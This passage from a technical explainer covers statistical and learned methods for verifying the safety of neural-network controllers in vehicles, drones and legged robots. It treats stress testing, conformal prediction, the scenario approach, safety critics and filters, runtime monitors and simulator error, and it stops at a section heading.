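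The choice of score matters most. *SCARCE* (2026) notes that even versions that use deep learning rely on the analyst to choose the quantity that defines the levels. The gap between two cars works well if collisions follow a gradual approach. It fails if a camera suddenly stops detecting the car ahead, because a run with a 60-metre gap may then be in more danger than one with a 20-metre gap, and the method would keep the wrong runs.

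### Finding a failure is easier than measuring its probability

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely way in which a system can fail. Warner and colleagues used it on the truck, in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in front. The truck's planner combines rules with numerical optimisation and is not a neural network, but the method uses only its inputs and outputs and would treat a network in the same way. It trains an opponent by reinforcement learning:

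1. At each time step, the opponent adds an error to the truck's estimate of where the other vehicle is.
2. It receives the logarithm of that error's probability as its reward, so improbable errors cost more.
3. If the run ends without a collision, it receives a penalty, which is larger the further apart the vehicles stayed.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the opponent to increase its total reward, and the next run begins.

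Plain simulation produced no collision in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs, the opponent caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test runs. When the researchers moved the cut-in point 5 metres forwards or back, it caused a collision in every run.

The 94.6% describes a truck whose sensor errors are chosen to cause collisions, so it does not estimate risk. By the 3/p rule, the 2,000 uneventful runs show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.0015 in this scenario, for the sensor noise that Warner and colleagues assumed. The collisions show that the probability is above zero, and engineers can study them to improve the planner.

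Warner and colleagues also found that the opponent's collisions all followed a similar pattern, and that it sometimes added errors that did not contribute to the crash. They compared it with a generative model that they repeatedly retrained on the most dangerous 30% of its own runs. This model caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but the collisions were more varied and involved errors that were far more probable. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked in time, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

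Simulation can look inefficient compared with an analysis that covers all runs at once. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) simulated a drone with six state variables as a small neural controller steered it past an obstacle along a planned path of 100 steps. A million runs produced only seven collisions. They also computed a *reachable set*, a region guaranteed to contain every state the drone can reach, and it overlapped the obstacle. They take this to show that reachability analysis can immediately detect failures that sampling is slow to find.

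A computed reachable set is larger than the true one, so its overlap with the unsafe region may be a false alarm. The seven simulated collisions proved that the danger was real. They also put the probability of a collision between 3 and 14 in a million, with 95% confidence, whereas the reachable set gives no probability.

A reachable set that does not overlap the obstacle can rule out a collision, which no number of safe runs can do. Nath and colleagues computed such a set in 36 minutes for a drone with 12 state variables. It stayed clear of the obstacle for all 100 steps, which rules out a collision from any of the start states they considered, under any disturbance within a fixed range. The result covers five seconds of flight along one planned path, with a controller of 16 hidden neurons. For a network of 756 neurons that planned the path itself, the computed set grew without limit, although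 the simulated runs stayed close together.

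## What can be guaranteed from recorded runs alone?

An analyst who has recordings of a system, but no equations or simulator, can still put an upper bound on the probability that the next run fails. One way is to count failures, as in simulation. If 59 independent runs contain no failure, the failure probability is below 0.05 with 95% confidence. Two other methods use more information from each run. *Conformal prediction* computes a region in which the next run will probably stay, and the *scenario approach* fits a set or a certificate function to the recordings. Both assume that the next run comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

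### Ranking the runs

Conformal prediction reduces each run to one number, its *score*, which is high if the run went badly or unexpectedly. For a car, the score could be the largest distance between its actual path and a predicted one. Lindemann and colleagues describe the procedure in a survey, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024):

1. The analyst fixes the prediction and the score before looking at the N runs set aside for calibration.
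2. The program computes the score of each calibration run and sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
3. It takes the score whose rank is (N + 1)(1 − e), rounded up, as the limit C.
4. The region consists of all paths whose score is at most C. A new run lies in it with probability at least 1 − e.

The proof uses only symmetry. If the new run is independent of the recorded ones and comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the joint ranking. With 19 recorded runs there are 20 places, so the new run has the highest score with probability 1/20, and the highest recorded score is a valid limit for e = 0.05. With 18 runs, that probability is 1/19, or about 0.053, which exceeds 0.05, and step 3 would require a 19th score that doesn't exist. The method needs at least (1 − e)/e runs, which is 19 for e = 0.05 and 999,999 for e = 10⁻⁶.

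The prediction can come from an unverified neural network. A poor prediction raises the scores and widens the region, but the guarantee still holds. An analyst can also skip the prediction and use the safety margin as the score. If the closest approach in 19 test drives was 31 metres, the next drive will keep a gap of at least 31 metres with probability 0.95.

The number of runs required does not depend on the state dimension or the horizon. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) explains that the horizon does not matter because one score covers the whole run, so staying in the region at every step counts as a single event. A separate 95% region for each time step gives a much weaker result because different runs may leave at different steps, a point that *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) makes about predictions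 over several steps. One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% chance of leaving among the steps. For 500 steps, this allows 0.0001 per step and raises the minimum from 19 runs to 9,999.

### What the 95% averages over

Conformal prediction needs 19 runs, compared with 59 for counting, because its 95% guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as over new runs. Suppose many analysts each record 19 runs, compute a region and test it on one new run. The new run stays inside the region in at least 95% of these tests. But some analysts will have recorded 19 unusually uneventful runs, and their regions will be too small to contain 95% of new runs.

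Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of the true coverage, the probability that a new run stays inside one particular region. If analysts each use 19 runs and a continuous score, about 14% of them get a region with coverage below 90%. With 999 runs, the coverage is nearly always between 93% and 97%. An analyst who wants 95% confidence that their own region has at least 95% coverage needs 59 runs, the same number as in counting, and must use the highest score. A simpler formula in the survey, based on Hoeffding's inequality, requires about 640 runs.

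The spread matters when an analysis computes many regions. For the image-controlled pendulum, Geng and colleagues calibrated 64 error bounds, one for each region of start states, from 60 runs each. Each bound has a 5% chance of having a true coverage below 90%, so about three of the 64 probably do.

The 95% is also an average over situations. If 5% of drives take place in fog, a region that contains every run in clear weather and none in fog meets the guarantee. Lindemann and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for each situation without further assumptions, such as a finite list of situations. With such a list, the analyst can calibrate separately for each one, which takes at least 19 runs per situation. But if the situations are cells of the state space, their number grows exponentially with the number of variables.

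### A drone with 12 state variables

Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, applied conformal prediction to a simulated drone with 12 state variables and random noise. Its controller, which comes from earlier work on learned policies, flies it to a sequence of goals within 5 seconds, or 5,000 time steps. The analysis had four stages:

1. The researchers simulated 20,000 runs and trained 451 small neural networks, each of which predicts the state at one time step directly from the start state. They interpolated between these networks for the remaining steps.
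2. A verification tool computed every state that the networks could predict from any permitted start state.
3. The researchers simulated another 20,000 runs for calibration. The score of a run was its largest prediction error, after scaling, over all variables and time steps.
4. They enlarged the predicted region by the limit from conformal prediction.

Training took about 34 seconds per network, and stages 2 and 4 took about two minutes each. The final region contains a new run from step 500 onwards with probability 0.9999. If the region does not overlap an obstacle, the probability of hitting that obstacle in those steps is at most 0.0001, on average over calibration sets. Counting failures gives a similar result, since 20,000 safe runs show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.00015. With the region, however, the analyst can check a new obstacle without further runs,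 provided that the controller doesn't react to the obstacle.

The state dimension does not affect the number of calibration runs, but it does affect stage 2. For a vehicle powertrain with 27 state variables and a large set of start states, the exact version of the verification tool was too slow, so Hashemi and colleagues used an approximate version, which produces a larger region than necessary.

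### Fitting a set to the samples

The scenario approach looks for the best set or function that meets a condition at every one of N independent samples. For example, an analyst can compute the smallest box that contains all the recorded runs. With 12 state variables, the box has 24 *decision variables*, a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. Samari and colleagues give a simple formula for the number of samples with d decision variables:

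N ≥ (2/e) · (ln(1/b) + d)

With confidence 1 − b, a new sample then violates the condition with probability at most e. For the box, setting e = 0.05 and b = 10⁻⁶ requires 1,513 runs. If the box does not overlap the unsafe region, the failure probability is at most 0.05, unless the recorded runs were unrepresentative, which has a one-in-a-million chance.

The number of decision variables matters because it limits how many samples can determine the solution. The run that reaches furthest in each direction fixes that side of the box, so at most 24 runs determine the box. A new run falls outside only if it is one of the runs that determine the box fitted to all N + 1 runs. Since every run is equally likely to be one of them, the probability that the new run falls outside is at most d/(N + 1) on average. With one decision variable this is 1/(N + 1), the same as for the highest score in conformal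 prediction. Lindemann and colleagues cite recent work that derives the conformal guarantee from a scenario problem.

| What the analyst fits | Decision variables | Samples for e = 0.05 and b = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| One limit on a score | 1 | 593 |
| A function with ten coefficients | 10 | 953 |
| A box, 12 state variables | 24 | 1,513 |
| A quadratic certificate, 12 state variables | 91 | 4,193 |
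| A quadratic certificate, 24 state variables | 325 | 13,553 |
| A certificate of degree 4, 12 state variables | 1,820 | 73,353 |

The state dimension enters the formula only through d. The formula also requires more samples than necessary. For one decision variable, it requires 593, while the exact condition requires 270. Increasing the confidence by reducing b from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² adds only 553 samples in every row.

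The theorem requires the condition at each sample to be *convex* in the decision variables, meaning that if two choices of the variables satisfy it, so does every weighted average of the two. Polynomial certificates meet this requirement because their value at a given state is linear in the coefficients, but neural certificates generally do not. Researchers have extended the scenario approach to non-convex problems, but the formula above does not apply to them.

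### What a fitted certificate proves

For the box, each sample is a whole run, so e limits the probability that a run leaves the box. For a certificate, a sample is usually a single state and what follows it, so e limits only the share of states at which the certificate's conditions fail, weighted by how often the analyst samples them. If that share is 5%, those states could form a strip next to an obstacle, and every run could have to cross that strip. The certificate's bound on the failure probability is no longer valid, because its proof needs the conditions to hold at every safe state.

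Random noise adds a difficulty because one condition concerns the certificate's expected value one step later. A single recorded step shows only one possible outcome, so estimating the expected value requires several steps from the same state, which recordings of a continuous system almost never contain. Wu and colleagues question how several earlier papers bound the error of this estimate. Those papers use an inequality that holds for a certificate chosen in advance, but their methods use the data to choose the certificate.

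Wu and colleagues sample disturbances instead of states, so they need the equations of motion. They search for a polynomial certificate whose conditions hold at every state for each recorded disturbance. From any state in the certified set, the system stays in the set for one step with probability at least 1 − e, and for k steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᵏ.

In a test with two state variables and e = 0.01, this method guaranteed a probability of 0.951 for five steps, with 99.9% confidence. The certificate had 15 coefficients, so the formula required 4,382 samples, and the computation took nearly eight minutes. Guaranteeing a probability of 0.95 over the cruise controller's 500 steps would require an e of about 0.0001. A quadratic certificate in six variables would then need about 680,000 samples, each of which adds a polynomial condition to the search. The method is also prone to fail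 when disturbances are large. For a jet engine model, it found no certified set even when e was 0.99.

### Where the exponential growth returns

A guarantee for every state requires some knowledge of what happens between the samples. Analysts usually assume a Lipschitz constant L for the quantity in the condition, like the one Lavaei and colleagues used for the compressor. If the condition holds with margin m at a sample, it also holds at every state within a distance m/L of that sample. The analyst therefore needs enough samples for these neighbourhoods to cover the state space.

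If each of n variables ranges from 0 to 1, covering the space with samples 0.1 apart takes about 10ⁿ samples. At ten samples per second, recording the 10¹² samples needed for 12 variables would take more than 3,000 years. The same spacing also leaves larger gaps in higher dimensions. The centre of a cube with sides of 0.1 is 0.07 from its corners in two dimensions and 0.17 in 12, so the margin has to be more than twice as large in 12 dimensions.

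A better algorithm would still need this many samples if it relied only on the Lipschitz constant. Suppose a ball with a radius slightly larger than m/L contains no sample. The condition could then hold with a margin of m at every sample but fail at the centre of the ball, and the data would be the same as if it held everywhere.

The scenario formula has the same problem when e must be tiny. In 12 dimensions, a cube that spans a tenth of each variable's range fills 10⁻¹² of the space. If samples are uniformly distributed, e must be below 10⁻¹² to rule out the possibility that the whole cube is in violation. For a quadratic certificate, that takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ samples.

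Samari and colleagues classify data-driven guarantees by what justifies inferring unrecorded behaviour from recorded behaviour. The table applies their classification to systems without random noise.

| Basis of the guarantee | Data needed | What it establishes | Growth with state dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Independent random samples | The condition holds except with probability e, with confidence 1 − b | Only through the number of decision variables |
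| Lipschitz constant | Samples that cover the state space | The condition holds at every state | Exponential |
| Known structure | Often a single run | The condition holds at every state, if the system has the assumed structure | Roughly linear for linear systems |

The statistical and Lipschitz methods suit simulators better than logs. Samari and colleagues point out that these methods need either many independent runs or runs started from chosen states, both of which are slow and expensive to collect on a real machine.

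Knowing that a system is linear can greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose a drone's next state is a fixed linear combination of its 12 state variables and four motor commands. One run of 16 steps can then determine all the coefficients, as long as the commands vary sufficiently and the measurements contain no noise. The run is therefore in effect a model, even if the method never computes the coefficients explicitly.

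Another useful structure is *monotonicity*, which means that runs never change their order. If one room starts warmer than an identical one and both receive the same heating, it stays at least as warm. If the whole system is monotone, the runs from the lowest and highest starting temperatures enclose all the others, so two runs are enough for any number of rooms.

A learned controller usually removes both properties. A neural network makes the closed loop nonlinear even if the drone is linear, and a network that controls a heater may heat a warm room more than a cool one. An analyst who examines the network separately can still use the structure of the physical system, but the short recording alone is no longer enough to determine whether the system is safe.

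### Random start states and worst-case images

Statistical and worst-case reasoning can also share the work. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, do this for controllers that steer by camera. They know the equations of motion but not how the surroundings will look to the camera. Their verification works as follows:

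1. A neural network learns to generate a camera image from the vehicle's state and ten extra numbers, which represent conditions such as lighting and road texture.
2. The researchers draw 2,000 random start states.
3. For each start state, a verification tool tries to prove that the vehicle stays in its lane for a given number of steps, whatever values the ten extra numbers take.
4. The share of start states with a proof, minus a margin for sampling error, is a lower bound on the probability that a run is safe.

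The guarantee is "semi-probabilistic" because it is statistical for the start states and worst-case for the images. The method therefore needs no probabilities for fog or low sun. Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin in step 4 as √(ln(2/b)/(2N)), which is 0.03 for 2,000 start states and 95% confidence. Even if the tool found a proof for every start state, the bound would be 0.97. The 3/p rule would give 0.9985 in that case, so a sharper inequality would give considerably better bounds for the best controllers.

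Ma and colleagues also trained controllers to be easy to verify in this way. They tested the controllers on a simulated taxiing aircraft, on simulated lane following and on a one-tenth-scale car in a model city. In all three settings, their controllers had significantly higher guaranteed safety probabilities than controllers trained with three other methods, and drove about as well.

The proof assumes that for every real image, the generator can produce one that differs by no more than a fixed amount. Data cannot confirm this for conditions that nobody photographed. The simulated settings used 20,000 images each, but the researchers adapted the generator to the model city with only 400 hand-labelled ones. The images were only 8 × 16 grey pixels, and Ma and colleagues name low resolution as a limitation.

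### When the next run is different

The statistical guarantees apply only to new samples from the distribution that produced the old ones. Retraining a controller changes that distribution, because the new controller takes the system to different states. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* addresses this case by separating the prediction error caused by noise, whose distribution stays the same under the new controller, from the error caused by the learned model.

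*Robust conformal prediction* allows for any kind of change in the distribution, up to a limited size. One version measures the change by the *total variation distance* τ, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new distributions. It calibrates for a coverage of about 1 − e + τ instead of 1 − e. Hashemi and colleagues used it for the powertrain, with 95% coverage, τ = 0.04 and 10,000 calibration runs. The limit was therefore the 9,902nd lowest score instead of the 9,501st.

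This protection fails once τ is as large as e, because the required coverage then reaches 100% and no finite region is enough. Stronger guarantees therefore tolerate less change in the world. A 95% region can tolerate a τ of almost 0.05, but the drone's 99.99% region could tolerate only a τ below 0.0001.

The analyst also has to know τ. Hashemi and colleagues use 0.04 as an upper limit for the scores when the variance of the noise rises by 20%. The same rise gives a distance of 0.044 for a single normally distributed variable, so their figure is plausible only if much of the prediction error comes from sources other than the noise. Measuring τ on the real system would take many real runs, which the analyst could instead use directly for calibration.

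*Weighted conformal prediction* accounts for changes in how often recorded situations occur. If 10% of the recorded drives were in rain but 40% of future drives will be, each rainy run gets a weight of 4 and each dry run a weight of 0.67. The method requires that the weights are known and that the car behaves in rain as it did in the recordings. Weighting cannot account for situations missing from the recordings, such as snow.

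*Adaptive conformal prediction* makes no assumption about the distribution and adjusts its prediction regions during operation. The program keeps a working error rate that starts at 0.05. With a typical step size of 0.01, each correct prediction raises the rate by 0.0005, which makes the next region slightly smaller. Each miss lowers it by 0.0095, which makes the next region larger. One miss cancels 19 correct predictions, so the long-run share of misses settles at 5%, no matter how conditions change.

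Lindemann and colleagues describe this guarantee as weaker because it holds only in the long run. It allows a hundred correct predictions on a clear road followed by several misses in a row when fog sets in. The prediction region also grows only after a miss, which is too late if the miss led to a collision.

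## Can failure risk be learned directly from experience?

Counting failures across runs gives a single estimate of the failure probability for one distribution of start states. A *safety critic* is a neural network that estimates the probability of failure from any given state. An engineer can train one from runs alone and use it to detect danger while the system operates, but training does not guarantee that its estimates are correct.

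### Learning from single steps

The recursion for the failure probability F(s, k) averages over all possible next states, whereas the critic learns from the one next state that occurred. For each recorded step from s to s′ with k steps left, the program sets a target:

- 1 if s′ is unsafe;
- 0 if s′ is safe and the run ends there;
- otherwise the critic's own estimate for s′ with k − 1 steps left.

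It then adjusts the network so that its output for s moves a little towards the target.

In the three-state chain from the first section, suppose the critic's estimate from Safe with three steps left is 0.010, and its estimates with two steps left are already correct, at 0.02 from Safe and 0.2 from Near. If a run moves from Safe to Near, the target is 0.2. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the target, the new estimate is 0.010 + 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.010) = 0.029. If the run had stayed in Safe, the target would have been 0.02 and the new estimate 0.011. One step in ten from Safe leads to Near, so the targets average 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.038, which is the exact failure probability from Safe with three steps left.

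The program doesn't need the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, because the runs visit the next states in those proportions, so it stores only the network. For a drone with 12 state variables, a critic with two hidden layers of 256 neurons has about 70,000 weights, while the table for a coarse grid has 10²⁴ entries.

A single critic can estimate failure risk for many states because it uses the same weights for all of them, so an update at one state also changes the estimates at similar states. A run of 500 steps provides 500 updates, while counting failures gives only one yes-or-no result per run. The critic also gives estimates for states that no run has visited, though these may be wrong.

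### Learning a safety margin

Much of the work on high-dimensional robots trains the critic on a safety margin instead of a probability. The critic then learns the value function V of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the lowest future margin under the best possible control, without the equations of motion that the solvers in the section on certificates need. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, showed how to learn this value from runs. In the form that later papers use, the target is

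(1 − γ) · ℓ(s) + γ · min{ℓ(s), V(s′)}

Here ℓ(s) is the current margin, V(s′) is the critic's value at the next state under the best available action, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

With γ = 1, the target would be the smaller of the present margin and the lowest later one. But that equation has false solutions, such as a critic that outputs −100 everywhere when no margin is ever below −100. Discounting with γ < 1 removes them. If two critics differ by at most D, their targets differ by at most γD, so repeated exact updates bring any starting guess to the same answer.

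That answer is slightly wrong, however. The car in the section on certificates needs 40 metres to stop before the wall. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, the exact solution of the discounted equation is positive at distances above about 35 metres, so a car at 37 metres would count as safe even though it would hit the wall. With γ = 0.999 the limit moves to about 39.5 metres, but learning takes about ten times as many updates.

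Fisac and colleagues checked their learned values against analytic and numerical solutions, and learned safe regions for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a related formulation, the learning updates lead to the solution of a discounted Hamilton–Jacobi equation as the time step shrinks. The proof applies to the exact solution of the updates, which a neural network only approximates.

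### Filters for walking robots

A *safety filter* sits between a controller and the machine and changes any action it rates as unsafe. Its critic takes a state and an action as input, so the filter can compare actions without equations of motion.

In *Winning a Won Game*, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a safety filter for a four-legged robot with 36 state variables, for which a grid with ten intervals per variable would have 10³⁶ cells. The robot has to cross a 25-centimetre gap, but its ordinary controller only walks towards the far side, so the filter has to produce the jump. One critic learns to identify the states on the far side from which the robot can stay safe, and a second learns to identify the states from which the robot can safely reach them. During training, one network searches for the safest actions while an opponent applies the most harmful pushes.

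The table compares this filter with two simpler ones in 1,000 simulated runs each, where a trained opponent chose pushes of up to 30 newtons.

| What the filter learned to do | Stayed safe | Crossed | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Cross without failing on the way | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Cross and stay safe afterwards | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

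The new filter clearly improves on the other two, but 13% of its runs still fail. That rate comes from counting runs, and the critics' values do not provide it. Oh and colleagues also show the jump on a physical robot but report no statistics for it. An earlier method, *MAGICS* (2024), produced a filter that kept the same type of robot upright through 25 seconds of tugging with a peak force above 120 newtons. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses that method in a two-player robot game where each observation has 62 numbers and each action has 12.

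In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained the filter itself as a network for a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The network learns to change each proposed action as little as possible, but it receives a large penalty if the critic rates the result as unsafe. The robot fails if any part of it enters an area that represents a person. Falling over is allowed, and the robot learned to fall away from the person after a hard push.

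Over 4,096 simulated walking runs, the filter raised the share of safe runs from 80.37% to 99.95%. Two runs still failed, so the 95% confidence interval for the failure probability is 0.00006 to 0.0018. When the simulation pushed the robot at the start, the share rose from 21.53% to 85.45%.

A much simpler filter did almost as well. It treats the robot as a disc moving at the commanded velocity and adjusts only that command. It also kept 99.95% of the walking runs safe, and 84.52% of the runs with a push, where its difference from the learned filter could be due to chance. The learned filter had a clearer advantage in walking performance, keeping 97% of the unfiltered controller's score, compared with 90% for the best equally safe simple filter.

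Filters can also reject safe situations. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines filters that work on a learned, compressed version of the state. If the compression puts safe and unsafe situations into the same cell, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to reject the safe ones too. Two of the three designs in its experiment kept the robot's planner from reaching most of its goals. The third, which compresses the state separately for safety, prevented most collisions and let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a filter.

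### Monitors that watch the controller

A monitor can also predict failures from numbers that the controller already computes. A controller trained by Q-learning outputs a *Q-value* for each action, which estimates the total future reward after taking it. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, use these values as follows:

1. They run the trained controller from many start states and label each run safe or unsafe.
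2. They round the Q-values and treat all states with the same rounded values as one group. For a cart-pole, this reduces 424,962 recorded states to 1,659 groups.
3. They describe each run by a list of which groups it has visited.
4. They train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict from this list whether a run is unsafe.
5. During operation, they update the list at every step and raise an alarm when the predicted probability, plus a margin, passes a threshold.

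The monitor of Xie and colleagues, by contrast, computes its risk from a finite model with counted transitions.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested their monitor on the cart-pole (4 state variables), a car that has to climb a hill (2), and a highway driving task (15). They report that it made accurate predictions, with few false alarms, about halfway through a run. A highway run lasts at most 30 steps, so halfway is at most 15 steps in.

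Accuracy can be misleading when failures are uncommon. Only 222 of the 4,000 highway runs used for training were unsafe, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on 94% of similar runs. A monitor that raised an alarm on 5% of the safe runs would produce 189 false alarms and at most 222 real ones. The margin in step 5 measures only how much the trees disagree. It shrinks as the engineer adds trees, even without new data, so it does not show how far the prediction is from the true risk.

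The method works only for controllers that choose from a fixed list of actions. It also relies on the Q-values changing in recognisable ways before a failure, but a controller that has badly misjudged a situation may produce ordinary values.

Newer monitors use the internal activations of much larger networks. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) fits a linear formula that uses the activations of robot controllers built on vision-language models to predict how much of the task remains. The monitor compares this prediction with the normal schedule. Training requires only successful runs, which are easier to collect than failures. However, the monitor might not raise an alarm if the robot knocks over a glass while keeping to the schedule.

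### A model-free filter with a proof

In most of these methods, neither the critic nor the filter is easy to verify. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler filter that solves a *quadratic program* at each step. Among the plans that satisfy a set of linear constraints, it finds the one whose first action is closest to the proposed action. An engineer would normally derive these constraints from the equations of motion, but here reinforcement learning finds them by trial and error.

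In tests on three systems with two to four state variables, including a cart-pole, the filter had no violations in 100 runs at each setting. An ordinary neural network trained for the same job violated the limits in up to 18% of time steps. A conventional equation-based filter found no solution at the highest noise levels on two of the systems. By the 3/p rule, 100 safe runs show only that the failure probability is below about 0.03.

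Suppose the next state is Ax + Bu, where x is the current state, u is the filter's action, and A and B are fixed matrices. The theorem describes a search over every safe state and every proposed action for the worst next state, meaning the one closest to leaving the safe region or furthest outside it. If that state is safe, the filter keeps the system safe forever.

The filter can be learned without a model, but this certificate requires the system matrices A and B. It also assumes linear dynamics without disturbances, whereas the cart-pole used in the tests has nonlinear dynamics. The search it requires is hard in general, although sum-of-squares optimisation can sometimes solve it. Yin and colleagues report violation rates for their filters, but no completed certificate.

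### Where learned estimates fail

Critics are least reliable where failures are rare. If a controller fails in one run out of 10,000, then 20,000 recorded runs of 500 steps each contain about 10 million steps and two failures. A critic that predicts zero risk everywhere matches all but two of its 10 million targets, because the other targets are its own predictions, which are also zero.

Starting extra runs in dangerous states helps and does not bias the critic, which estimates the risk from a given state. Making gusts stronger does bias the critic, unless the program corrects for this with importance weights. Gaps in the data can reduce safety even in small problems. Zhang and colleagues normally add runs in which a backup network chooses the safest actions. When they left these out, the average share of safe runs in a test with two state variables fell from 100% to 84%, and results varied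 widely between repeated trainings.

Errors also feed back through the target. If the critic underestimates the risk at a state, the states that lead there get targets that are too low, and so do the states before them. Suppose each fit to the targets is off by at most e. The total error D is then at most e + γD, which gives D ≤ e/(1 − γ). With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 the limit is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Also, e is the largest error over all states, which training does not measure.

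Choosing the action with the highest estimated safety margin biases that estimate upward. Suppose ten actions all have a true margin of zero, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.5 metres, so a state with no margin appears comfortably safe.

No general theorem bounds the error of a trained network at every state. Zhang and colleagues call their critic a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate, and Oh and colleagues say their guarantees do not automatically extend to learned values. In their 2026 review, Kushwaha and Biron list as an open problem whether learned certificates remain valid under approximation and changing conditions.

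A learned filter can fail badly even on a simple system. Nath and colleagues (2025) used one as a baseline for a simulated wheeled robot that follows a planned path. The filter overrode the controller whenever an action looked unsafe, yet only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. They attribute this to training that enforced the safety conditions only at sampled states. Their filter was a neural barrier function, but the same problem applies to a critic trained by reinforcement learning. The study tested this filter on only one task, so the result does not give a typical failure rate.

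A safety filter can simulate what would follow each proposed action instead of relying on a critic. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no violations in two tasks with such a filter, over five repeated training runs. The filter needs a reliable simulator while the system operates.

### Checking the critic on fresh runs

Researchers usually accept that the critic may be wrong and measure its performance after training. The simplest way is to treat the controller and filter as one system and count failures in new runs. Hoeffding's inequality then applies regardless of how the system was trained. For the wheeled robot, the 1,000 runs put the failure probability between 0.50 and 0.57 with 95% confidence, which is enough to reject the filter.

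Conformal prediction can set the threshold for an alarm. The engineer collects 19 new runs that end in failure. For each run, the engineer records the critic's highest risk estimate among those made at least two seconds before the failure. If the lowest of these 19 values is the threshold, the next failing run will trigger an alarm at least two seconds before it fails with probability at least 0.95, on average over calibration sets. If only one run in 1,000 fails, collecting 19 failures takes about 19,000 runs. The threshold may cause many false alarms, so the engineer has to measure the false alarm rate on safe runs.

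An engineer can also check the critic's probabilities by starting 738 runs from states where its output is close to 0.1. If about 10% of the runs fail, the output is right on average for those states, though half of the states could have a failure risk of 0.2 and the other half no risk.

These checks restore a statistical guarantee for a fixed critic under the test conditions, but they do not make its output reliable at every state. The engineer also has to repeat them after retraining the controller or letting an alarm change what the machine does. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) instead keeps checking a learned certificate during operation, although stopping at an alarm leaves the task unfinished. In its experiments, no fault-free run raised an alarm, and 83 of the 180 runs with faults left the safe region when nothing stopped them.

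Certifying a very small failure probability by counting failures takes as many runs with a critic as without one. A critic can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate that probability if it guides importance sampling, as the risk-ranking network of He and colleagues did. A poor critic then makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the sampling still covers every way the system can fail.

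## Where do the runs come from, and how far can a simulator be trusted?

Nearly all the runs in the last three sections came from simulators. A simulator is itself a probabilistic model. Its equations and random numbers determine how likely each next state is, but it can produce runs without anyone calculating those probabilities.

Drawing one next state at random takes far less computation than tabulating the probability of every possible next state. A program simulates one step of a drone's flight by drawing a random gust, applying the equations of motion and updating 12 numbers. To fill in one entry of the transition table, it would have to find every gust that carries the drone from one cell to another and add up their probabilities, and a coarse grid has 10²⁴ such entries. However, simulation gives information only about the states that occur in its runs. The 738 runs of 500 steps from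 the first section contain 369,000 steps, so on a grid of 10¹² cells they would reach at most about one cell in 2.7 million.

Building a realistic simulator can take more work than running it. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) lists the obstacles for robots that handle everyday objects. Someone has to collect or create a digital version of each object. Soft objects, liquids and people are hard to simulate accurately, and making the simulated camera images look enough like real ones can take months of expert work. Each run then takes additional time, such as the 47 seconds for the self-driving truck.

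### How a simulator's error passes into the estimate

Suppose the simulator's probability for any event in the next step is within 0.001 of the true one, whatever the current state. We start the simulator and the real machine in the same state and match their random events as closely as possible. While they are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 0.999. The chance that they are still together after 100 steps is therefore at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905. One can fail without the other only after they have separated, so their probabilities of failing within those 100 steps differ by at most about 0.095.

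If a simulator leaves out a fault that has a 0.001 chance of occurring at each step and crashes the real machine immediately, a controller that never fails in simulation will fail in 9.5% of real 100-step runs.

| Largest error in one step | Largest shift over 100 steps | Largest shift over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.39 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.049 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 |

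More simulated runs do not reduce this error. Three million safe runs show with 95% confidence that the failure probability in the simulator is below one in a million, but if the simulator omits the fault, the real probability is still 0.095. To support a claim of one in a million over 500 steps by this argument alone, the simulator would have to be accurate to about two parts in a billion at every step.

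The bound is often far too pessimistic, because many errors have no effect on safety. It is also useless for small, steady errors. If the simulator puts the gap between two cars at 60.00 metres and the real gap is 60.01, the simulated and real states never match exactly, and the bound on the shift is 1. The effect on safety then depends on whether the error grows. Suppose the simulator adds an error of 1 centimetre at each step. If the controller halves any deviation at every step, the total error never exceeds 2 centimetres. If the system amplifies deviations by 10% per step, the total reaches nearly 12 metres after 50 steps.

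A controller trained in the same simulator may also have learned to rely on the simulator's errors, for example by braking late because the simulated tyres grip too well. Tests in that simulator would not reveal the problem.

### A video model as a simulator

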